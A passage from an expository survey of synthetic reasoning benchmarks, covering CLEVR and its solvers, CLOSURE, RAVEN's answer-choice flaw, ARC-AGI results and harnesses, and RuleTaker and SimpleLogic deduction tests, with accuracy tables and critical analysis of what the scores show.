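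MAC scored 98.9 per cent. With a tenth of the training data it scored 85.5, while the other leading models scored between 49 and 55. Hudson and Manning say that CLEVR allows no shortcuts around the reasoning it requires. That claim is too strong, because CLEVR's designers had already found some.

### Solvers trained on programs

CLEVR's training data also include the program behind each question. In *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) trained an LSTM-based network to translate questions into programs. The system then uses a small neural network, called a module, for each operation in the program and passes the output of one module to the next. The modules all have the same design and learn their different jobs from the answers.

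*Transparency by Design* (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018) introduced TbD-net, which gives each kind of module a design suited to its job. Most modules pass on a map of the image that highlights the relevant objects, so a person can check each step. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) went further in *Neural-Symbolic VQA* and wrote the operations by hand in ordinary code. In their system, NS-VQA, one network turns the image into a list of objects, another turns the question into a program, and the code runs the program on the list.

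| Solver | Program annotations used in training | Accuracy on CLEVR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Relation Network | None | 95.5 |
| FiLM | None | 97.7 |
| MAC | None | 98.9 |
| Learned modules | 18,000 | 95.4 |
| Learned modules | All 700,000 | 96.9 |
| TbD-net | Ground-truth programs throughout | 99.1 |
| NS-VQA | 270 | 99.8 |

NS-VQA needed so few programs because its designers had supplied the rest of the procedure. It is quite close to the hand-built system that CLEVR's designers had warned about, although it still learned to read the images and questions. *Closed Loop Neural-Symbolic Learning* (2020) supplies even more by hand, including a dictionary that links "how many" to the counting operation and "red" to the filter for red objects.

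Programs also let researchers check how a system reached an answer. Yi and colleagues found that the 2017 system with learned modules, when trained on 9,000 annotated programs, answered with 88.6 per cent accuracy but recovered only about half of the correct programs. It tended to write long, wrong programs that still led to right answers. The comparison may exaggerate the problem, since two different programs can be equivalent, but the system's programs often did not explain why its answers were right.

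*Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that module networks that learn to write programs lose a lot of accuracy on CLEVR when they train without correct programs. The paper's own system follows the grammatical structure that an ordinary parser finds in the question, and an early version scored 89.3 per cent in the comparison by Yi and colleagues. MAC's higher score without programs is therefore better evidence that a network can learn CLEVR's procedures from answers. MAC's designers fixed the number of steps and the structure of the cell in advance, but the network learned from the data what to do at each step.

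### Swapped colours and longer questions

CLEVR came with an out-of-distribution test called CoGenT (Compositional Generalization Test). In condition A, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In condition B, the two shapes swap colours. Spheres can have any colour in both conditions.

When the early attention model was trained on condition A and tested on condition B, its accuracy on the colours of cubes and cylinders fell from 85 to 51 per cent, while its accuracy on the colours of spheres stayed about the same. The spheres appear in the same new pictures and the questions about them have the same form, so the model's trouble was with the new pairs of colour and shape.

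Later solvers did better overall but still lost more than 20 points. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after further training on 30,000 questions from condition B.

| Solver | A, before | B, before | A, after | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention model | 80.3 | 68.7 | 75.7 | 75.8 |
| Learned modules, 18,000 programs | 96.6 | 73.7 | 76.1 | 92.7 |
| FiLM | 98.3 | 75.6 | 80.8 | 96.9 |

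Johnson and colleagues argue that a system that never sees a red cube has no incentive to learn that "red" means a colour and not a shape. A similar objection was made to the jump split in SCAN. But CoGenT includes spheres of every colour, which give a learner some evidence that colour and shape can vary separately, so it seems a fairer test than the jump split.

Retraining restored nearly all the lost accuracy on condition B, but accuracy on condition A fell by about as much as accuracy on B rose. A system that had learned to treat colour and shape separately should have stayed accurate on both. These networks seem to have replaced one set of expected colour-shape pairs with another, although training on both conditions together would probably have avoided this. Mascharka and colleagues report that TbD-net, after training on a small amount of data with the new combinations, beat the previous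 best on CoGenT by more than 20 points.

FiLM had learned more about colour and shape as separate properties than its ordinary answers showed. To answer a question about cyan cubes, Perez and colleagues took its γ and β values for the same question about cyan spheres, added those for brown cubes and subtracted those for brown spheres. On the questions where this method applied, about a third of those in condition B, accuracy rose from 71.5 to 80.7 per cent without retraining. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests that combine images and language, attributes the drops on CoGenT to heavy reliance on which properties occurred together in training.

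Longer questions caused a different failure. Johnson and colleagues trained their module system only on question templates whose programs averaged fewer than 16 operations. It scored 95.9 per cent on these short questions and 55.3 per cent on longer ones, where the attention model scored 64.3 per cent. Its programs for the long questions referred to the right objects but left out some steps. Training on questions and answers of both lengths, without additional programs, raised the score on long questions to 77.8 per cent.

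Questions written by people were harder still. The same researchers asked crowdworkers to write questions about CLEVR images that a smart robot would find hard, and kept those that most other workers could answer. MAC scored 57.4 per cent and FiLM 56.6 before training on these questions, and 81.5 and 75.9 after training on about 18,000 of them. Many of the questions use unfamiliar words or need new skills, such as understanding reflections, so the low scores do not show that the models failed to learn the skills CLEVR covers.

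### CLOSURE

*CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) avoids both of these problems by keeping CLEVR's images, words and operations and changing only how phrases are combined. CLEVR can identify an object by its position ("the cube left of the ball") or by a property it shares with another object ("the cube that is the same size as the ball"). Its generator uses positional phrases in many kinds of question but matching phrases in only a few. *CLOSURE* puts matching phrases where CLEVR allows only positional ones, creating seven new question forms.

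For example, a CLEVR question might be whether the thing in front of the yellow block is the same colour as the cylinder. A CLOSURE question makes the same colour comparison but describes the thing as being the same size as the yellow block. A system that understands both the "same size" phrase and the colour comparison should be able to answer it.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The numbers in brackets are the same system's scores on the closest CLEVR questions, which use a positional phrase in place of the matching phrase. "Tensor modules" are the learned modules from 2017, and "vector modules" are a new design described below. The systems in the last two columns generate their own programs.

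| New form, with an example | FiLM | MAC | NS-VQA | Tensor modules | Vector modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position inside a match: "the same material as the object left of the ball" | 93.4 (98.5) | 99.0 (98.8) | 98.3 (100) | 95.6 (98.3) | 97.2 (98.5) |
| Match inside a position: "behind the cube that is the same colour as the ball" | 62.0 (98.5) | 76.8 (98.8) | 97.3 (100) | 79.8 (98.3) | 97.3 (98.5) |
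| Comparison with a match | 66.2 (98.9) | 65.3 (99.2) | 96.1 (100) | 89.2 (99.2) | 95.3 (99.4) |
| Comparison with a match and a position | 65.8 (97.7) | 66.2 (98.9) | 95.4 (100) | 89.8 (98.9) | 94.4 (98.9) |
| "And": "left of the ball and the same size as the block" | 41.4 (96.1) | 63.7 (98.9) | 33.3 (100) | 37.6 (99.0) | 32.5 (98.1) |
| "Or": "cubes, or cylinders the same size as the ball" | 34.4 (91.0) | 75.2 (95.3) | 69.5 (100) | 34.1 (94.4) | 64.9 (92.7) |
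| "Or" with a match and a position | 35.2 (75.0) | 70.4 (91.6) | 50.4 (100) | 25.5 (93.1) | 47.4 (89.9) |

Some of these scores are close to what guessing would give. The comparison questions have two possible answers, so 65 per cent is a weak result. The answer to an "or" question is always 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely, so FiLM's scores of 34 and 35 per cent are no better than guessing. For "and" questions, which are about an object's size, colour, material or shape, guessing gives about 36 per cent if all four properties come up equally often.

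The comparison with the closest CLEVR questions makes this strong evidence. The two sets have very similar structures, so question length or general complexity is unlikely to explain the drops. The "and" questions do contain an extra "is", but the results did not change when Bahdanau and colleagues removed it.

NS-VQA did best on the comparison questions and badly on the logical ones. Its code carries out any correct program, so its errors came from translating questions into programs. The translator is a recurrent network with attention, of the same general kind as those that had done poorly on SCAN. Results also varied widely between training runs. Every run scored essentially 100 per cent on CLEVR, but the standard deviation on the first type of "or" question was 28 points, so CLEVR scores did not show which runs had learned a general rule.

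### A narrower channel between modules

The module networks' failure was more surprising, because their designers had intended the modules to work in any arrangement. Bahdanau and colleagues tested the modules without the translator by supplying the correct programs at test time. The old modules still scored only 44.8 per cent on the first type of "or" question and 64.9 per cent on "and" questions, so they had not learned operations that work at any position in a program.

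They suspected that the old modules passed too much information to each other. Each old module outputs 128 × 14 × 14 numbers, about 25,000 in all, and a module may come to depend on details that only its usual neighbours produce. In the new design, a module keeps only the highest value of each feature across the image, which leaves a short list of numbers. Each module also receives the image directly as input.

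With correct programs, the new modules scored about 98 per cent or more on four of the seven forms, 91.5 and 88.6 on the two "or" forms, and 86.3 on "and". Only the "and" score was far below the corresponding CLEVR score. Two intermediate designs, one that gave the old modules access to the image and another that also shared their internal weights, did not close the gap. This supports the explanation that the improvement came from the shorter output. But the new modules cannot correct a wrong program, so the complete system still did badly on logical questions.

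Training on a few examples of the new question forms restored much of the lost accuracy. Bahdanau and colleagues added 36 questions of each form, 252 in total, to the training data and repeated them many times. NS-VQA then scored at least 99.5 per cent on six of the forms without being given their programs. It scored only 51.2 per cent on "and" questions because its search never found the right programs. When they supplied the programs, it scored 100 per cent on all seven forms. MAC improved to 93 per cent on "and" questions but stayed between 80 and 84 per cent on comparisons, where the corresponding CLEVR scores were about 99 per cent.

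### Did the solvers learn to reason in steps?

The solvers arguably did learn multi-step visual reasoning, but only over the question forms they had seen. There is good evidence for this. The test images were new, and only about 12 per cent of the distinct test questions had appeared in training. In one of Hudson and Manning's published examples, MAC's attention moves from a green ball to the red cylinder on its left, and then to the yellow cylinder the question asks about, without settling on the other red objects.

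Such maps show which parts of the input a network attends to but not what it computes from them, and published examples may not be typical. But they are consistent with another experiment, in which MAC lost 18.5 points when each step used the whole question instead of selected words. Every solver also did well on at least one of the CLOSURE forms, so none had simply memorized complete question templates.

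The evidence is weaker for FiLM. Perez and colleagues found that its γ and β values grouped questions by basic operation in the first layer and by overall purpose in the last, which suggests some internal order. But a version that used the question in only one of its four blocks still scored 97.3 per cent. The network could have worked through several steps after that, but the score alone does not show that it did.

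The defence seems about right for MAC, but it implies that MAC lacked a large part of what CLEVR was supposed to test. MAC could answer comparison questions, and it could find an object by a matching property, but it scored only about 65 per cent when a question required both. A person who could do each reliably would not need new training to do them together. CLOSURE shows that these trained networks lacked this ability, which is called compositional generalization. It does not show that they lacked the individual skills, and the success of retraining on 252 examples suggests that they had many of them.

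NS-VQA's reasoning over the list of objects is fully general within CLEVR's world because people wrote it. The system learned only to recognize the objects and translate the questions, and its failures on CLOSURE came from mistranslating them.

### Rearranged scenes, vehicles and photographs

In *Measuring CLEVRness* (2022), Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski trained a program to move objects in a scene without changing the correct answer. It had no access to the internals of the model under test, yet it easily found arrangements that made strong CLEVR models answer wrongly. Because the program searches for failures, its success is weak evidence of how often a model would fail on an ordinary scene. But the shapes and questions were familiar, so new vocabulary cannot explain the errors.

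*Super-CLEVR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simple solids with vehicles and their parts. It varied visual complexity, redundant wording, the frequency of each concept and the combinations of concepts, one at a time. Its probabilistic version of NS-VQA, which represents uncertainty about each object, was the most robust of the tested models on three of the four changes. Separating perception from reasoning therefore helped beyond CLEVR's own images, even though people had supplied the rules.

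In 2019, Hudson and Manning released GQA, a benchmark of questions generated from detailed descriptions of real photographs. MAC scored 54.1 per cent on it, compared with 41.1 for an LSTM that saw only the question and 89.3 for people. MAC's lead over the question-only LSTM was 13 points on GQA, down from about 52 on CLEVR. GQA requires a system to recognize a far greater variety of objects, so the smaller lead could come from poor recognition as well as poor reasoning. Even so, MAC's near-perfect score on CLEVR did not predict how well it would do on photographs.

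Scores on CLEVR itself stayed close to the ceiling. *A Concept-Centric Approach to Multi-Modality Learning* (2024) lists a score of 99.7 per cent for MDETR, a later network that links phrases in a question to objects in the image. More recent work uses CLEVR to train vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. In 2025, the R1-V project trained a model with 2 billion parameters on CLEVR counting questions, rewarding correct answers. Its developers reported that after 100 training steps it counted objects in Super-CLEVR images better than a model with 72 billion parameters. The test covered only counting, and the smaller model had already seen vehicles in pretraining, unlike the models that first solved CLEVR.

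## RAVEN and ARC: abstract visual puzzles

CLEVR's questions specify what to look for in a picture, but in an abstract visual puzzle, a system sees a few pictures that follow an unstated rule and has to find the rule and apply it. Psychologists use such puzzles to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and two well-known AI benchmarks, RAVEN and ARC, are based on the same idea. Systems could work out RAVEN's answers from the answer choices alone. ARC has no answer choices and took much longer to solve, and researchers still disagree about what the high scores on it mean.

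### RAVEN and its answer choices

The psychologist John Raven published his Progressive Matrices in 1938. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of drawings with the last one missing, and the test-taker picks the drawing that completes the pattern. For example, the number of shapes might grow by one along each row while their colour stays the same. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues released RAVEN, a set of 70,000 generated puzzles of this kind, each with eight candidate answers. People scored about 84 per cent on RAVEN, and later that year a specialized network called CoPINet scored 91.4 per cent.

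*Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, by Hu, Ma and colleagues, first appeared in 2020 and identified the flaw in RAVEN. The benchmark's generator made each wrong answer by changing one attribute of the right one. If the right answer is a medium-sized grey triangle, the generator might change its shape three times (to a square, a pentagon and a circle), its size twice and its shade twice. Five of the eight candidates are then triangles, six are medium-sized and six are grey. Only the right answer has the most common value of all three attributes, so anyone can pick it out from the eight candidates without seeing the puzzle.

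Hu and colleagues gave models only the eight candidate answers, without the rest of the puzzle. Guessing would score 12.5 per cent. An ordinary image network scored 71.9 per cent, and CoPINet scored 94.2 per cent, higher than its score with the whole puzzle. CoPINet is designed to compare the candidates with each other, which probably helped it find the pattern.

Their corrected version, I-RAVEN, builds the wrong answers in stages. The generator changes one attribute of the right answer to get a second candidate, then another attribute of both to get four, then a third attribute of all four to get eight. In the example, the candidates might be every combination of triangle or square, medium or large, and grey or black. Each value now appears in four candidates, so none is more common than its alternative.

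Given only the candidate answers, the image network scored 12.2 per cent on I-RAVEN and CoPINet scored 14.2. Given the whole puzzle, CoPINet scored 46.1 per cent, about half its score on RAVEN. Both datasets use the same rules, so harder rules cannot explain the drop. CoPINet still did much better than guessing, so it could make some use of the panels, but far less than its RAVEN score had suggested. Hu and colleagues' own network reached 60.8 per cent, and a later specialized network, the Scattering Compositional Learner, reached about 95, so networks could learn these rules from examples without the shortcut.

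### ARC and the search for programs

François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so each ARC puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples of it. Each example is a pair of coloured grids, before and after the rule is applied. The solver receives a new "before" grid and must produce the "after" grid exactly. In one puzzle of this type, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects and keep everything between them. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colours.

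People write ARC's puzzles by hand, so it is not strictly a synthetic benchmark. But the puzzles are as artificial as RAVEN's, and researchers have since written programs that generate more examples of them. Chollet published 800 of the original 1,000 puzzles and held back the rest for testing. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). One is fully private. The other is "semi-private" because testing a commercial model means sending the puzzles to the company that runs it, so they could leak.

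Johan Sokrates Wind won the first public ARC contest in 2020 with program search. He wrote simple grid operations, such as cropping to an object or filling a shape. His program searched for chains of these operations that turned each "before" grid into its "after" grid, then applied them to the test grid. With 100 operations, there are a million possible chains of three, which a computer can check quickly. This method solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles, and all the contest entries together solved about half.

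Wind's program finds a rule from a few examples, but it does so by trying enormous numbers of combinations of concepts that Wind supplied. This is not the efficient learning Chollet wanted to measure. About half of the hidden puzzles could evidently be solved this way, so solving them was weak evidence of such learning.

Progress was then slow. The best score on the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, was still 33 per cent at the start of 2024. ARC Prize (2024), the organization that now runs the benchmark, reported that the year's contest raised the best score to 55.5 per cent. The leading methods included training a language model further on the examples in each test puzzle.

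### Small networks trained on the puzzles themselves

In June 2025, the Singapore company Sapient announced that its Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) had scored 41 per cent on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles. HRM has 27 million parameters, far fewer than most language models, and was not pretrained. Its designers attributed the score to its brain-inspired architecture, in which a slow planning module alternates with a fast working module.

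ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a test of that explanation. HRM scored 32 per cent on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. When the researchers replaced the two modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size, the score on the public puzzles fell by only about 5 points. Feeding the network's answer back in for revision mattered more. One round added 13 points, and eight passes gave twice the score of a single pass.

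HRM also differs from a human solver in that it answers from the test grid and an identification number for the puzzle, without receiving the puzzle's examples. During training, it learns which change goes with each number, using each puzzle's examples and many rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of them. At test time, it answers several altered copies of the test grid, reverses the alterations in its answers and takes a majority vote.

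The network never trains on the answers to the test grids, so this is not cheating, but it can attempt only puzzles whose numbers it has trained on. When ARC Prize trained HRM on only the 400 evaluation puzzles, leaving out 560 others its designers had included, HRM still scored 31 per cent. Most of the score therefore came from learning each test puzzle separately, with very little from experience with other puzzles. In effect, training writes a small program for each puzzle into the network's parameters. An earlier system by Liao and Gu, which trains a new network on each puzzle alone, scored 21 per cent.

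The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, simplified this approach and used 7 million parameters. It scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and won ARC Prize's top paper award for 2025. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) analysed the released model and found that its score also depends on altered copies and voting.

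Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, later tested how much these networks learn without altered copies or voting. They generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids, and trained TRM and VARC, a small vision network, on the examples. TRM got 7.4 per cent of the test grids right and VARC got 17.6 per cent. VARC got all ten grids right on only 2 per cent of the puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle instead of three, it got 77.4 per cent of the grids right, and all ten right on 58.3 per cent of the puzzles.

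So VARC could represent many of these rules but could not learn them from three examples. On bAbI, a similar improvement after better training suggested that the benchmark's narrow training set was the problem. The small number of examples doesn't excuse VARC's failures in the same way, because ARC is supposed to test learning from very few examples.

### Right answers and the rules behind them

Large language models did badly on such puzzles at first. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found a large gap between GPT-4 and people on ConceptARC, a set of easier ARC-style puzzles that each focus on one concept, such as "inside and outside". Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better. At the end of 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent on semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, or 88 per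 cent with more computation. By July 2026, ARC Prize had verified a score of 97.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, so ARC-AGI-1 is essentially solved.

Models took longer to score well on ARC-AGI-2. At the end of 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified was Claude Opus 4.5, at 37.6 per cent. In February 2026, Google reported a verified score of 77.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

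*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether reasoning models solve such puzzles in the intended way. The researchers gave three models the 480 test grids in ConceptARC and asked for the answer and a rule in words. They then sorted the rules by hand into three kinds. An intended rule uses the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the examples without using that concept. A wrong rule does not fit the examples, though it may still give the right answer on the test grid.

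The table shows the percentage of correct grids and the share of each type of rule behind them. The models received the grids as digits and could run Python code. The human data come from an earlier study in which people saw coloured pictures.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0 |
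| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 73 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27 per cent of o3's right answers therefore came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. Excluding the unclassifiable rules raises the human figure to about 9 per cent.

Many of the unintended rules used the digits that stand for colours. In the puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the intended rule depended on which shape lay at the bottom of a stack. Claude instead looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This gave the right answer and would have done so on the puzzle's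 other test grids, so ordinary scoring could not have distinguished Claude's rule from the intended one.

A third case resembles RAVEN's flaw on a small scale. The examples in one puzzle left only two plausible answers, a line at the top or a line on the right, so a rule that did not capture the intended concept would still be right about half the time.

This method is open to reasonable doubt because a model may not have used the rule it stated, although the stated rule matched the submitted grid in more than 90 per cent of cases. The labels were also somewhat unstable. When the researchers ran 48 of the test grids three times each, a model's rule fell into the same category every time for only about 55 per cent of them. But the overall proportions barely changed, so the totals are more reliable than any single example.

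It is also debatable whether using the digits is a mistake. Little in a digits-only input indicates that the digits' order is meaningless, and nobody has tested whether people given digits would use them too. Beger and colleagues reply that earlier work treated high scores on this digit format as evidence of humanlike abstraction. Their results undermine that inference, whether or not the models' rules were sensible.

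Accuracy could also understate a model's ability. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures instead of digits, only 29.2 per cent of its grids were correct, but 40.0 per cent of the rules it gave were the intended ones. It often got the size of the grid wrong or misplaced an object.

In a preliminary test of GPT-5.2, a newer model, the researchers replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&". Its scores over two runs on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles fell from 77 and 81 per cent to 63 and 67. On ARC-AGI-2, they fell from about 23 per cent in both runs to 17 and 13. Beger and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted to the digits. That is plausible, but rows of punctuation may also be harder for language models to process. Replacing the digits with letters would have been a useful control.

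### Using a rule in other ways

Someone who understands a puzzle's rule should be able to do more than fill in one grid. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) therefore gave models five other tasks for each of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The models had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid.

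GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved between 84 and 89 per cent of the puzzles in the ordinary way. These three and two weaker models passed all five tasks on between 21 and 58 per cent of the puzzles, and on between 1 and 8 per cent of 50 new handmade ones. Gemini and Claude had similar ordinary scores, but Gemini passed all five tasks on 58 per cent of the original puzzles and Claude on 38 per cent.

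These drops look large partly because a single slip on any task counts as failure. As a check, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything. It failed at least once in 25.5 per cent of trials when it did each of the five tasks once, and in 20.2 per cent when it did a typical one of the tasks five times. This suggests that asking for different uses of a rule exposed some extra failures, but that repetition alone would have produced most of the failure rate.

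The models also answered each task in a new conversation, so they had to find the rule again every time. Their answers often contradicted a program they had written correctly, which the researchers treat as a sign of false understanding. But a correct program will disagree with almost any wrong answer, so the contradiction shows little beyond the wrong answer itself. Most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, and the researchers did not measure how often people would pass all five tasks. The results are good evidence that these models were unreliable, but weaker evidence that they had never found the rules.

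Mondorf and colleagues found similar unreliability with the ordinary task. The best language model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one of the ten test grids right on 93 per cent of puzzles, but all ten on only 23 per cent. It got 63 per cent of the grids right overall. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all ten right on only about 1 per cent of puzzles, so it must have been much more reliable on some puzzles than on others. Still, a solver that applied the correct rule carefully would get all ten right. Qwen3.5-27B is a fairly small open model, and the study did not include the strongest commercial ones.

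### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces single puzzles with small turn-based games, all of which people can solve. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs, so a system that tries everything will score badly even if it eventually wins.

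In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the semi-private games with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference comes from the harness, the software that sends the state of the game to the model and carries out the model's moves. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down and loses the rest of its reasoning between requests. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve that hidden reasoning and to condense a long conversation so that the model can continue it.

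| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly matters. With the Standard harness, higher settings generally help, but even at the highest, Astra scores 34 points lower than it does with the adapter and no reasoning effort. On the runs solved with both harnesses, the adapter also used 49 per cent fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and took less than a third of the time.

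OpenAI had argued for this approach before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed all six levels of one game with OpenAI's own harness, although no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

Neither harness tells the model how a game works, so the higher score does not come from a shortcut like the one in RAVEN. The adapter also seems closer to the human test, since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Astra's 62.7 per cent therefore probably understates its ability to work out the games, much as limited memory lowered a network's scores on ToM-bAbI. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should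 be able to succeed with it. It now publishes both scores.

Mixing the two leads to bad comparisons. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7 per cent.

### Do the scores show abstraction?

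Astra's efficiency is the best evidence that they do. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. To win with so little exploration, Astra must have found something general about how each game works. It also recorded each game's objects, rules and planned moves in a compact notation of its own.

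Some support comes from the internal values of another model, Qwen3.5-27B, which Mondorf and colleagues recorded after it had read a puzzle's examples. They measured how often these values were closer to those for a puzzle with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, than to those for a puzzle with a different one. In the middle of the network this happened 73.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The figure was still 71.6 per cent when they compared only puzzles that looked alike, so appearance explains little of the result.

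But VARC scored higher on this measure, at 86.2 per cent, though it completed only 2 per cent of the puzzles. A network can evidently group puzzles by operation without being able to solve them. The researchers also did not test whether altering the internal values changed the answers, so the grouping may play no part in how the models solve puzzles.

Beger and Mitchell's group has developed the opposing view in most detail. They define abstraction as finding the concept a person would find and being able to use it flexibly. By that definition, o3's reliance on colour numbers is a shortcut and counts as a failure even when the answer is right. Their evidence mostly concerns models older than Astra, and puzzles with only a few examples, where several rules often fit. In a game, a wrong idea about the rules is more likely to lead to a failed move that reveals it.

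The two sides are partly arguing about different abilities. Astra's results are strong evidence that a model can find rules that work in unfamiliar games, but much weaker evidence about whether its concepts resemble human ones. The games also have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, which is why ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI. A developer could also train a model on many similar games, and testing it on hidden games would not show how much that training had helped. One way to find out would be to keep the rules but change the format in which the model receives the games, as the symbol test did for ARC-AGI-1.

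## RuleTaker and SimpleLogic: deduction from generated rules

A deduction problem states the rules and the solver only has to apply them, whereas in an ARC puzzle the solver has to find the rule first. Each question in bAbI's deduction task needed just one rule. Later benchmarks required chains of several rules, and Transformers soon scored close to 100 per cent on them. One of these networks then failed on problems with the same words, sentence forms and logic, because a different procedure had generated them.

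### A chain of written rules

In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020), Clark, Tafjord and Richardson generated sets of facts and rules, with statements to judge true or false. Their program writes up to 16 facts and 9 rules in logical notation, works out everything that follows, and translates the result into simple English. Any statement that does not follow counts as false. The rules change from one set to the next, so a network can't memorize them in training.

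One of the problems asks whether the squirrel is green. It contains about 20 sentences, but only two facts and three rules matter:

- The lion eats the squirrel.
- The lion sees the squirrel.
- Anything that eats the squirrel is rough.
- All rough things are young.
- If something young sees the squirrel, the squirrel is green.

The lion eats the squirrel, so the lion is rough. Because the lion is rough, it is young. Because it is young and sees the squirrel, the squirrel is green. This proof has three steps, so the problem has a depth of three.

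Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa on problems up to a given depth and tested it on problems up to depth 5. They called the trained networks RuleTakers, and the name is now also used for the benchmark. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Depth of test problem | Trained on depth 0 | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 57.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
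| 2 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 99.8 |

The network trained up to depth 3 did almost as well on depths 4 and 5, so it passed an out-of-distribution test that many SCAN systems would have failed. The scores far below 50 per cent occurred because a network trained only on depth 0 learned to call everything false unless a sentence stated it, and most of the deeper test statements were true.

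Other tests by the same researchers were less reassuring. They took true statements and removed one sentence that the proof needed, which should have changed the answer to false. The network's answer changed 81 per cent of the time. In the squirrel problem, five sentences were necessary, but the network still answered "true" when any one of three of them was removed, so it was not relying on the complete proof. On the largest of four handwritten rule sets about electrical circuits, the network trained up to depth 5 scored 76.7 per cent, while the one trained up to depth 1 scored 97.5. Most of the errors involved a kind of statement that the generator had rarely produced. Clark and colleagues claim only that the networks imitate the answers of a formal reasoner, and leave open whether the networks reason.

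### The same problems sampled in two ways

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) took up that question in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, using a narrower class of problems called SimpleLogic. Every fact has the form "Alice is tender". Rules have one to three conditions, as in "If elegant and tender, then homely", and there is no negation. A problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives, whose meanings don't matter, and up to four times as many rules, with a depth of at most 6.

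The researchers sampled these problems in two ways. Rule-Priority picks facts and rules at random, then computes whether the statement in question follows. Label-Priority first marks each adjective true or false at random, then picks facts and rules that agree with the marks. Both methods can produce any problem in the class, but with different probabilities.

They generated 560,000 problems with each method and trained BERT, a pretrained Transformer similar to RoBERTa, separately on each set. The table gives the percentage accuracy at each depth.

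| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
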